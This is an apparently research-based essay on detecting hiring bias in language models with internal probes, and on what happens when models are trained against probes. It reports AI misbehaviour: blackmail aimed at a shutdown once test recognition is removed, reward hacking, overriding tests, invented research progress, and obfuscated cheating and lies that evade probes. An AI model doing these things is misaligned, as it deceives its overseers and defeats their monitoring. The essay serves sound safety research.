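Inoculation leaves the unwanted behaviour available under some prompts by design. Reflection training may leave it available too. The best evidence is Anthropic's own ablation, in which removing the ethical words made the trained model's summaries almost as dishonest as the original model's. The training had apparently left intact whatever produced the misleading summaries, and the new representations were suppressing it.

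For the hiring assistant, this would mean that the competence probe still gave group A's candidates a score of 1 after training, but a new representation of fairness kept the association from affecting their ratings. That might be good enough for applicants. It would also suit anyone who thinks the assistant needs the stereotype to recognise prejudice. But the association could still affect the rating of any résumé that did not activate the fairness representation.

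The method also might not work for hiring at all. The benchmarks tested honesty in a single model, and one had only 27 transcripts. The researchers say they do not know how widely the method generalises, or whether it can teach anything more specific than a general disposition to consider ethics in a certain kind of situation. The hiring company needs something more specific, because an assistant could think about fairness on every résumé and still misjudge the same candidates.

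The underlying account of the J-space has some independent support. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a contribution from Neel Nanda, who reproduced some of the findings on an open model. This makes it less likely that the J-space is peculiar to Claude, but it does not establish that reflection training would work equally well on other models.

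### Practised behaviour and the J-space

A more basic objection is that a prejudice may not pass through the J-space. When Anthropic's researchers deleted the most active J-space contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, recognised whether a passage was positive or negative, and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, although its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Anthropic describes the abilities that survived as automatic, like a person's grasp of grammar.

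A link between names and competence could easily be automatic too. The model would have seen it many times in pretraining, and using it takes no more deliberation than judging whether a sentence is positive. Reflection training would then change what the assistant considers when it reasons about a candidate, but not the quick evaluation it forms while reading the name. The Anthropic researchers raise the same possibility for misaligned behaviour in general. A habit that training reinforces often enough might become a fixed circuit that no longer uses the J-space. The J-lens would then stop showing it, and reflection training would influence it less.

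*Pranav Viswanath's Shortform* reports an informal experiment that illustrates the problem. Viswanath split the representations of concepts such as "secrecy" into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and added each separately to the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model immediately reported the part inside but denied noticing the part outside, even though that part still affected its behaviour.

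People, too, often invent explanations for what they have done, as Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out in their commentary. The two neuroscientists helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the J-space research. They cite earlier work by Anthropic in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it used. If a model's account can differ that much from its reasoning, training the account may leave some of the reasoning unchanged.

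Whether information enters the J-space can depend on the task, however. Dehaene and Naccache note that a model tracks the number of characters in a line without using its J-space, but the count enters the J-space when the model is asked for it. Asking whether a candidate's name affected the rating might likewise bring an automatic association into the J-space. The engineers could check this by looking for competence words in the J-lens's output with and without the question. If the words appeared only with the question, training on the answer might still fail to affect the association when the model rates résumés without being asked.

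### Learning the approved words

The training might also teach a model to represent the right words without acting on them. Another of Anthropic's experiments shows that a J-space representation need not affect behaviour. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. When it clearly preferred one, they began its answer with the other. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, as if to introduce an objection, yet Claude still argued for the option it had been given in 88% of cases. A hiring assistant might likewise represent "fair" and "unbiased" at every candidate's name while its ratings stayed the same.

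The ablation shows that this did not happen in the honesty experiment, at least for the fabricated bugs, but it could happen with heavier training. The method works because a model that talks about honesty tends to act honestly. In an exchange described in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Steven Byrnes argued that this tendency comes from human writing. If people everywhere had said "I'm gonna be honest" and then lied, training a model to promise honesty would teach it to lie. Byrnes was objecting to character training, which he expects to work less well as further training moves a model away from what it learned in pretraining. The essay replies that developers could repeat the alignment training often enough to keep the model from drifting far.

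Kutasov and colleagues found evidence on both sides. Models that remembered more of the constitution also did better on the blackmail test, so they had not merely memorised it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. This suggests that they had learned some of the constitution as facts about a character called Claude and did not fully apply it to themselves.

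Reflection training also makes some evidence about a model less useful. Developers can no longer give much weight to the model's account of what it was considering, because they trained that account. The J-lens becomes a less independent check, because the training directly changes what the model is disposed to say. If an assistant represents more words about fairness, words about incompetence could fall further down the lens's list without the assistant being any less prejudiced. The competence probe would be less affected, because the engineers fitted it to a concept that the reflections do not directly train.

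The engineers would do best to judge the method by the assistant's ratings. If they had held out some prompts that brought out the bias before training, they could check whether the gap between groups had closed on those prompts, and whether the assistant now overrated weak candidates from group A. They could then ablate the words about fairness. If the gap came back, the association would still be active. If the gap stayed closed, the training might have weakened the association, or the assistant might be correcting for it with representations that the ablation missed.

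## Whether silent associations change behaviour in untested conditions

Under all four views, the engineers would still want to know whether an association that has not affected the assistant's recommendations ever will. Causal interventions can show that a representation can affect behaviour, but the representation may still be a poor predictor, for instance if the model responds to it only when researchers push it far beyond its usual range. To test whether an association predicts bad behaviour, researchers can measure it in many models and check whether the models with the strongest associations behave worst.

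### Bias that appears when the task changes

Karvonen and Marks found hiring bias in language models on realistic prompts, even when the models were instructed not to discriminate. They averaged each model's results over four such instructions. Adding details about Meta raised the gap between Black and white candidates' interview rates in Mistral Small 24B from 2 percentage points on plain résumés to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

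An engineer would have struggled to guess which prompts to test. When the commercial models had to reason in writing before they answered, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The bias was about as large without Meta's language about diversity, which had seemed a likely cause. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the race or gender signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

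The internal edit links this bias to race and gender directions that engineers can read in the activations. Karvonen and Marks found these directions with short synthetic prompts, then applied their midpoint edit while the models read real résumés. The gap usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The edit also worked on anonymous résumés where the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as the one for Howard University, a historically Black institution. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the edit lowered the scores of Mistral Small 24B by 0.1 points and Gemma 3 12B by 3.7 points. In settings where the models had shown no bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%.

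The bias on long prompts therefore depended on a representation that engineers could have found with short ones. This is good evidence that internals matter, but the researchers edited the representation of group membership, not a link between a group and competence, and they did not measure whether the models made such a link. A probe for prejudice against Black candidates might even have predicted bias in the wrong direction, since these models favoured them. The models presumably represented race on the plain résumés too, so finding that representation would not have shown which prompts would produce bias.

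Asking for a comparison can also bring out bias. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with GPT-4, which showed little or no bias on three standard benchmarks. On one of them it correctly answered that it lacked the information to decide on 98% of the ambiguous questions. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a word association test like the one that Sun and colleagues used, in which a model pairs each word with one of two groups. The score is

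bias = (share of group 1's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group 2's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

Suppose the labels are Julia and Ben, and the list has seven words about weddings and seven about offices. If the model pairs Julia with five wedding words and two office words, and Ben with the rest, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. An even split would score 0. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which scores 1, the maximum.

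A second test had the models make decisions that could reflect these associations. Each model wrote short profiles of two people and then divided two roles between them. Given a Black and a white job candidate, GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary's post and the white candidate for an executive's. Across the eight models, each test showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

The average bias was moderate for associations and smaller for decisions. Bai and colleagues report t statistics of 76.39 and 36.25, but with tens of thousands of prompts even a slight bias produces a large t. Dividing each by the square root of the number of responses gives standardised effects of about 0.42 for associations and 0.22 for decisions. If each decision is between two options, an effect of 0.22 means that roughly 61% went against the marginalised group, compared with 50% for an unbiased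 model.

GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time. It agreed 91% of the time that women should study science and 100% of the time that they should study humanities. The hiring company's engineers submitted résumés one at a time, so their results are a poor guide to the assistant's answer if a manager later asks which of two candidates should lead a project and which should take the minutes. But these associations were not silent, because Bai and colleagues measured them from what the models wrote, on a kind of task that the benchmarks had left out.

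### A representation that can change hiring decisions

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked inside the model for a bias much like the hiring assistant's. They define implicit bias as bias that a model encodes in its internal mechanisms but does not directly express in its outputs on realistic tasks. To measure how competent a model takes someone to be, they wrote sentences that an expert might say, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and others that a novice might say. They then subtracted one average activation from the other:

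e = average activation on expert sentences − average activation on novice sentences

expertise score = h · e / ‖e‖

Here h is the activation at the last token of the prompt, and dividing by the length of e makes the score a distance along that direction.

They tested three open models with two to nine billion parameters. Each prompt asked a work question from one of 20 occupations and ended with a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The expertise score rose when the user claimed a relevant profession, as it should, but it also shifted with race, gender and income. Gemma 2 2B gave white and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma 2 9B gave Black and Hispanic women the highest scores and white men much lower ones. Karvonen and Marks found hiring bias in the same direction in the same family of models, though neither study tested whether one explains the other.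 Stating a relevant occupation usually narrowed the differences between groups in two of the models but often widened them in Gemma 2 9B.

The answers varied less. Fuentes and Mueller measured the answers' reading level, reasoning that a model writes more simply for someone it takes to be a novice. The level varied little with the user's race or gender, but it did vary with income. Reading level is a coarse measure, because a model could give one user worse advice than another in sentences of the same difficulty.

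To test whether the expertise direction can affect decisions, the researchers had each model judge 111 résumés for an information technology job, under names that signalled different races and genders. As the model judged them, the researchers added the direction to its activations or subtracted it. The table shows the percentage of candidates each model would hire.

| Model | Direction subtracted | No change | Direction added |
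|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

Steering along the direction can clearly change hiring decisions, but Fuentes and Mueller steered strongly. Where they report the strength, it was five or ten times the average difference between the expert and novice sentences. A candidate's name is unlikely to move an activation that far.

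In Llama 3 8B, a representation also affected decisions without predicting them. Subtracting the expertise direction cut the model's hiring rate by more than half, but among unaltered résumés, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. The model's ordinary decisions seem to have depended more on other qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork.

In their appendix, Fuentes and Mueller report no significant differences by race or gender in hiring rates or expertise scores. This does not support their conclusion that the internal signals behind hiring differ between groups even where hiring rates do not. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, hiring rates ranged from 76.6 to 80.2% across the four groups, and average expertise scores from 67.0 to 67.3. Internal differences appeared when users described themselves in a question, but not when a name appeared on a résumé. So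 for race and gender, neither task shows both that a person's group changes the internal score and that this change leads to an unfair result.

### How well associations predict decisions

Researchers were already asking whether measured associations predict unfair decisions when most language systems ran on word embeddings. An embedding is a fixed list of numbers for a word, and words with related meanings have lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of bias compares a word w with two sets of words, A and B:

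association of w = average cosine between w and the words in A − average cosine between w and the words in B

If "she" has a higher average cosine with words about family than with words about careers, the embedding associates women with family.

Much of the research on reducing bias assumed that lowering the association scores of embeddings would make the systems built on them fairer. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested this by making embeddings more biased as well as less, and training a new system on each version. The systems either worked out whom a pronoun referred to or detected hate speech. Across hundreds of trained models, association scores and unfair performance had no correlation or a negative one in most conditions, and a moderately high correlation in a few. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised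 developers to look for bias directly in the application.

Later work found that the link between internal associations and behaviour depends on how the associations are measured, including which dataset is used. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several measures in five language models trained to guess people's occupations from their biographies. Some measures correlated strongly with the bias in those guesses, others only weakly. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with task bias when researchers computed both on the same dataset. When computed on a different dataset, the measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in task bias.

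*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with association scores built from the words in the task tests. It found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but still little or no correlation for hate speech. Even with an association score of zero, the pronoun systems showed a bias of about 0.1 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1.

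These results are a problem for the hiring company because an association measure predicts best when researchers build it from the task they care about, and the company's engineers want warnings about tasks they have not thought of.

Recent models can also hold strong associations without acting on them. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which signal that a family belongs to the elite. For each surname, the models spread 100 points across levels of school and university prestige. Seven gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, and Gemini 3.6 Flash gave them 62 more. The models then scored matched applications for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Gemini's scores for elite and common surnames differed by a hundredth of a point. In five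 models, the difference was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Results for the other three were less precise and showed no consistent advantage for elite names.

When Abdullah X let the models decline to guess, Gemini still inferred high status from every elite surname, while four other models declined every time. Yet Gemini and some of the models that declined each gave the applications almost equal scores, so whether a model stated an association did not predict whether it would use it.

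The correlation between the strength of the association and the bias in decisions was 0.20 across the eight models and 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, and neither was distinguishable from zero. But eight models are too few to estimate a correlation well, and these models showed hardly any decision bias for the association to predict. On a task where they did discriminate, the models with the strongest associations might still be the most biased. Abdullah X also had the models score applications one at a time, the format in which Bai and colleagues found less bias, and measured the associations from the models' answers rather than their activations.

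Bai and colleagues found a link between associations and decisions when they gave GPT-4 both tests in a single prompt. The odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high at the maximum association score as at a neutral one, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. This probably overstates how well a separate measurement would predict decisions, because GPT-4 had just written out its associations when it made the decision, and the decision used the same concepts. Bai and colleagues also tried predicting the decisions from embeddings, which is closer to reading a model's internals, but these predicted less well than the written associations. The embeddings came from other OpenAI models because the researchers had no access to GPT-4's own, but the written associations were also the better predictor in Llama 3 8B, an open model.

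### Hostile and deceptive content

Engineers can test for prejudice by changing a name and keeping everything else the same. Deception is harder to test for because a model may recognise the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did in an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude access to a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down that day. Before Claude had written anything, the J-lens listed words such as "leverage" and "threatening", as well as "fake" and "fictional". Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it said in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

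The researchers then ablated the directions for "fake", "fictional" and about two dozen related words. Claude now called the situation a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%). A developer who saw no blackmail in 180 runs would normally infer that the true rate was below about 2%. That inference fails if Claude acts differently when it thinks a situation is real. Natural language autoencoders have shown that Claude often represents a situation as a test without saying so.

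The experiment gives less support to the idea that hostile words in the J-lens predict hostile acts. Even when its recognition of the test was removed, Claude attempted blackmail in only about 7% of runs. In most of the others, it reasoned that blackmail would be wrong regardless of its situation. The 7% rate also doesn't estimate how often Claude would blackmail a real executive, because no ordinary prompt would remove its representations of being tested so thoroughly.

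The strongest case for paying attention to silent signals comes from a model that other researchers deliberately trained to reward hack. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. It then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and became misaligned in other ways too. After safety training, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when working as a programming agent.

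At each of these stages, Anthropic's researchers gave the model 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for a function to check whether a credit card number was valid. They made the answer begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared among the J-lens's top ten. A comparison model without the documents or the reinforcement learning showed essentially none. The words were common after the model had trained on the documents and became more common once it had learned to cheat. They became less common after safety training but did not disappear.

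If a developer had tested the final model only in chat, the J-lens would have given a warning that was missing from the model's answers. But the words it showed had appeared before any reinforcement learning, when the model had only trained on text about cheating. They may have been an early sign of a disposition to cheat, or just a trace of the documents. The experiment also follows only one model through its training, so it cannot show how often such words lead to misbehaviour elsewhere. The J-lens showed no sign of deception on requests that did not involve code, so a developer would have had to use it on programming requests to get the warning. Testing the model as a programming agent would also have revealed the misbehaviour.

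The researchers found a similar signal in a model trained to exploit known flaws in its graders and to conceal that aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. In both cases the researchers already knew what was wrong with the model, which made it easier to recognise the relevant words.

Without that knowledge, the same words are ambiguous. When Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, an automated auditor returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The J-lens listed "fake", "fraud" and "injection". These words referred to the false results, which Claude had recognised as an attempt to manipulate it. Claude then ignored the results without saying so and reported made-up research progress. A developer who only counted words about deception would have flagged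 the conversation without learning whether the problem was the search results or Claude's answer.

A silent signal can be stronger where it changes the model's behaviour less. In the experiment where researchers began Claude's answer with an option it disfavoured, the word "BUT" appeared in the J-space, yet Claude argued for that option in 88% of cases. In another 11% it stopped writing, and in the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. The researchers also began some answers with a false statement, such as the wrong capital city, or with a choice that clearly did not fit the person described. Claude corrected those answers or stopped in nearly every case, and defended them in 3%. Yet "BUT" was much weaker in those answers than in the ones that began with an option Claude disfavoured.

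Claude can evidently act on an objection, but in this case it did not. Perhaps a preference between animal welfare and cheaper food is a weaker reason than a factual error for Claude to contradict its own text. A developer who took "BUT" as a sign that Claude was about to resist would have been wrong almost every time. An internal signal may represent an evaluation that other considerations outweigh, or an option that the model goes on to reject. But the experiment does not show that unvoiced preferences are harmless, because the researchers examined only the rest of the same answer, and such a preference might still affect a later choice.

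### Comparing internal measures with output tests

Instead of measuring internal associations, developers could run more tests on outputs. Karvonen and Marks found hiring bias in models by writing better prompts, and Bai and colleagues found bias by asking models to choose between people. Bai and colleagues' output test also predicted decisions better than embeddings did. But both measures used the same concepts as the decisions, so the result does not show which would better predict failures on unfamiliar tasks. To find out, researchers would have to test whether internal measures predict such failures better than output tests do, or at least whether using both works better than using output tests alone.

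The hiring company could try this on a small scale. Its engineers would train perhaps 40 versions of the assistant, using different base models and data, and keep only versions that passed the original résumé test. They would record the competence probe's score for each version and spend the same effort on additional output tests. After they had written down both sets of predictions, a separate team would try the versions on long prompts, side-by-side comparisons and real applications. The engineers could then fit

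log odds of a later failure = a + b × (output test score) + c × (internal score)

to half of the versions, and check whether including the internal score gave better predictions for the other half.

Suppose that ten of the 40 versions turn out to discriminate, and that the probe had fired on eight of those ten and on six of the other 30. The chance that a version discriminates is then 8 in 14 (57%) if the probe fired and 2 in 26 (8%) if it did not, compared with 25% overall. The probe would be useful if the engineers had no other evidence. But if the additional output tests had caught nine of the ten without a false alarm, the probe would have added almost nothing.

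The engineers would need versions of the model that differ in how much they discriminate, because a set as even-handed as Abdullah X's models would leave almost nothing to predict. They should fit the probe on different material from the final tests, since a correlation that holds only within one dataset can't predict discrimination in new situations. They should also say in advance which group they expect the model to disadvantage. If they predicted a bias against group A and found one in its favour, the probe would have detected a bias but pointed to the wrong remedy.

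The same comparison would be harder for deception, because serious failures are rare and a capable model might conceal them. Researchers could use models deliberately made deceptive, so that they know the right answer, but a measure that detects implanted faults may miss faults that arise in ordinary training.

Until someone runs such a test, the engineers can best use the competence probe to decide what to test next. If it fires on group A's names, they can ask the assistant to compare candidates from different groups, add the company's description to the prompt, or tell the assistant to be more selective. If a bias appears, they can correct it in the recommendations. If none does, the probe score is still weak evidence of a risk, and they have to decide whether that evidence justifies training against the association. They should run the comparison before any such training, while the probe's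 score is still informative.

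## What happens when a model is trained against a probe

If the additional output tests find no bias but the competence probe still fires on group A's names, the engineers may decide to train against the probe anyway. Since 2025, researchers have trained models against probes for lying, cheating, toxic language and harmful advice. Some of the models improved, and others learned to evade the probe. The outcome depends largely on how researchers use the probe's score in training and on whether the model has an easier way to earn its reward than evading the probe.

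### The two terms of the gradient

Suppose a model writes answer y with probability π(y). The answer earns a task reward r(y), and the developer subtracts λ times a probe score s(y), which the probe computes from the model's own activations as it writes. The average reward is

J = sum over y of π(y) × [r(y) − λ s(y)]

Both π and s depend on the model's weights. Write ∇ for the change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. The product rule then gives two terms:

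∇J = sum over y of ∇π(y) × [r(y) − λ s(y)] − λ × sum over y of π(y) × ∇s(y)

Because ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇log π(y), each sum is an average over the answers the model writes:

∇J = average of [r(y) − λ s(y)] × ∇log π(y) − λ × average of ∇s(y)

The first term changes which answers are likely. The second changes the activations behind a given answer, so that the same words get a lower score.

Standard policy gradient methods, the kind of reinforcement learning that developers normally use for language models, keep only the first term because they treat each reward as a fixed number. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that such training never directly pushes a model to produce the same text with different activations. Backpropagating through the probe adds that push.

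Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write out the same two terms. They caution that activations can still shift when the second term is dropped, as a side effect of training that changes the words. If the shift lowers the probe's score for a cheating answer, that answer earns more reward from then on.

The hiring company's probe reads the activation at the candidate's name, before the assistant has written anything, so the score for a given résumé is the same number, c, whatever the assistant recommends. The penalty adds −λc × (average of ∇log π(y)) to the first term, and that average is always zero because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are. A penalty in the reward would therefore not push the assistant to change. To target the association, the engineers would have to backpropagate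 through the probe, or read the activations while the assistant writes and hope that the scores vary with its wording.

### An honest answer and two kinds of cheating

A model can evade a probe by writing different text, even when no gradient passes through the probe. Suppose a programming model can solve a problem honestly, cheat plainly, or cheat in wording that the probe scores as mostly harmless. Honest code sometimes fails, so it earns an average task reward of 1, while either kind of cheating earns 2. The probe scores the honest answer 0, the plain cheat 1 and the disguised cheat 0.2. Before training, the model gives these answers with probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001.

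The developer also applies a KL penalty of strength β. If training finds the best trade-off, the most common answer will be the one with the highest value of

value = r − λ s + β × ln p

where p is the answer's original probability. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the KL penalty counts heavily against answers that the original model hardly ever gave.

| Probe penalty λ | KL penalty β | Honest | Plain cheat | Disguised cheat | Most common answer |
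|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.88 | 1.65 | Plain cheat |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.54 | 0.62 | Plain cheat |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.99 | −0.12 | 1.25 | Disguised cheat |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.98 | −0.46 | 0.22 | Honest |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.99 | −4.12 | 0.45 | Honest |

A moderate probe penalty with a weak KL penalty only replaces open cheating with disguised cheating. Strengthening either penalty makes honesty the best choice. A larger probe penalty works because the probe still partly detects the disguised cheating. If the model found wording that the probe scored at 0, no value of λ would help, but a KL penalty of 0.2 would still be enough.

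### Cheating at programming

Taufeeque and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They asked four models to write Python functions and showed them the test case used to score each function. Because of a penalty on length, copying the expected result into the code earned a higher reward than solving the problem. The researchers then subtracted a deception probe's score from the reward and varied the strength of both penalties.

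Some models became honest, and others learned obfuscated policies, writing text that presented the cheating as acceptable. By the end of training, this text often got lower probe scores than honest answers. Stronger probe and KL penalties made honesty substantially more likely in all four models. When both penalties were strong enough, the models solved problems honestly and passed all the tests as often as models trained with no incentive to cheat.

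The activations changed too, but the penalty did not seem to cause this. In models trained on the same tasks without a probe penalty, the AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. At 0.38, a probe more often than not scores an honest answer as more deceptive than a dishonest one. Adding a probe penalty did not make the shift larger. A new probe fitted to examples of this kind of cheating still detected it perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00.

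So the models still represented the cheating, but apparently no longer as a kind of deception. The share of their responses that described the cheating as acceptable rose from 10–40% before training to 45–65% afterwards. General deception probes that the researchers fitted after training also performed poorly, so refitting a probe does not automatically solve this problem. The new probe succeeded because it was fitted on labelled examples of the relevant behaviour.

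Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) reported less reassuring results with penalties in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function testing its code. They ran each experiment ten times, and most runs with a penalty from a general deception probe still ended in cheating. The model first exploited kinds of text that the probe already misjudged. Once cheating was common, the model's activations also shifted, and the probe's score for the same text fell by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

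One of the *Atlas* researchers later examined these models and proposed that training on text that cheats may change what a model counts as deceptive, which would lower the probe's score without the model specifically learning to fool it. The score for a fixed set of cheating answers fell by 0.17 in models trained with no probe penalty and by 0.25 in models trained with one. On a 20-question quiz, the original model endorsed overriding the tests 6 times, the model trained without a penalty 10 times and the model trained with one 14 times. Fine-tuning the original model on the evasive answers, with no probe and no reward, lowered the score by 0.27 and raised the number of endorsements on the quiz to 12.

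This explanation fits the derivation, because the reward changed the text, which then changed the activations. It gives developers a better idea of what to prevent, but the probe becomes less reliable either way.

Wong and colleagues also compared ways of using the probe. Penalties that made up a larger share of the reward suppressed more cheating, but were weakly correlated with more drift in the activations. The harshest version doubled the weight of the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score. In 40% of those runs, the model wrote only wrong answers that lowered that score. A gentler method, screening, drops flagged answers from training without penalising them. It prevented drift entirely, but the model could still learn to cheat in ways that the probe had misclassified from the start.

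Accuracy alone did not determine how well a probe worked for training. The researchers simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real probes and language-model judges of similar or higher accuracy. A model can learn to exploit a real probe's mistakes because they tend to recur on the same kinds of text, whereas random mistakes have no pattern to exploit.

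Probes fitted to the specific loophole did better. In preliminary experiments from December 2025, with three runs per condition, a penalty from such a probe prevented cheating in every run, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. In the later study, a probe fitted to cheating from three earlier runs again suppressed cheating. When the researchers repeated those three runs with the probe in place, the activations did not drift. In seven new runs, the activations drifted as much as with the general probe, but cheating remained suppressed, so a developer who checked only the rate of cheating would have missed the drift.

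Other tasks gave mixed results. In a medical chat task, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Combining a more sensitive screening probe with easier questions reduced this by about 22 percentage points. In a biography task, where the model could earn reward by inventing details, a similar combination reduced invention by only 9 points. The probe used there caught 68% of the examples in its own dataset but only about 30% of the inventions that emerged during training.

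### Scores from the original model

Developers can prevent drift in the activations from affecting the reward by running the probe on a copy of the original model. The copy computes its own activations from the answer, so training can change the score only by changing the text, and ∇s(y) in the derivation is zero.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) shows that training a model against a lie detector does not guarantee honesty. Cundy and Gleave wrote about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer, and fitted a linear lie detector to 5% of them using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Simulated raters then judged the remaining pairs with the detector's help. An undetected lie scored 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1, so the best strategy was to tell lies the detector would miss.

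The first experiments used GRPO, a policy gradient method where the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from those that score higher than the rest. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the model learned to lie in more than 85% of its answers. When the detector caught 95%, the model lied in only 8%. The KL penalty mattered most with the weaker detectors. At a detection rate of about 70%, the model told undetected lies roughly 90% of the time under a weak KL penalty and almost never lied under a strong one.

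Cundy and Gleave also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of the model's own attempts. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. They think this is because the model gets little chance to discover which lies the detector misses.

One model, trained against a detector that caught 57% of lies, lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all its answers scored below the detector's threshold. Many of these lies still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also flagged more truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave always ran the detector on the original model's activations, though, so the experiment doesn't show what a new probe would have detected in the trained model.

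In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a model against a toxicity probe and then fitted new probes to it. They had Gemma 3 1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments from the internet. They used a probe on the original model to identify the most and least toxic reply to each comment, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the least toxic one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. After training, two probes that had not been used in it separated toxic from harmless replies with an AUC of 0.938, and two newly fitted probes reached 0.926.

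When a text classifier chose the replies instead, toxicity fell further, to 11%, but the held-out probes dropped to 0.866 and the new ones to 0.770. Training on a probe's choices preserved the representation better than training on judgements of the text. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer one reply over another according to its activations encourages it to keep representing the difference. They ran each condition only once and found the measurements noisy, so the comparison needs repeating.

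Goodfire's experiments on false statements, which the company cites in support of intentional design, also used a copy of the original model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to find doubtful claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B. The model could then keep, retract or correct each claim, and other probes on the frozen original supplied the reward. To discourage text that merely fooled the probes, the researchers multiplied the probes' score by a language model's ratings of the response's readability and relevance.

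The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model making fewer errors in the first place and 13 from its corrections. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the model more careful in its later claims. Training accounts for only part of the reduction, since the untrained model made roughly 30% fewer false claims when it had the same monitoring and insertions.

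The reward probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 possible corrections, the success rate was almost the same whether they ran the probes on the original model or the trained one. The task probably helped, because when a model has low confidence in a claim, it can usually retract it. This gave the model an honest way to earn the reward that was, in Nanda's terms, easier to learn than defeating the probes. Studies that reward a model for misbehaving undetected have found that it can learn to do so, but they give it no honest way to earn the reward.

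### Backpropagating through the probe

The hiring company would probably need the second term of the gradient, and the evidence on that method is less encouraging for fixed probes. In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma to predict toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. When they added the probe's score to the loss and let the gradient pass through it, the share was 35%, a difference of three replies on 100 test prompts. The probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 for the same kind of probe after training without a penalty. Newly fitted probes reached 0.973.

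AUC can understate the damage to the probe, because it stays the same if every score falls by the same amount. Wehner and Fritz think something like this happened. If so, a developer who kept the old threshold would have missed many toxic replies, even though the probe still ranked them correctly. Choosing a new threshold would restore most of the probe's accuracy.

Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen used a probe as the only alignment signal in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They started with two models that readily answered harmful requests. At each step the model wrote some answers, and the gradient moved the activations to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, with a margin:

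probe loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + w · h + b)

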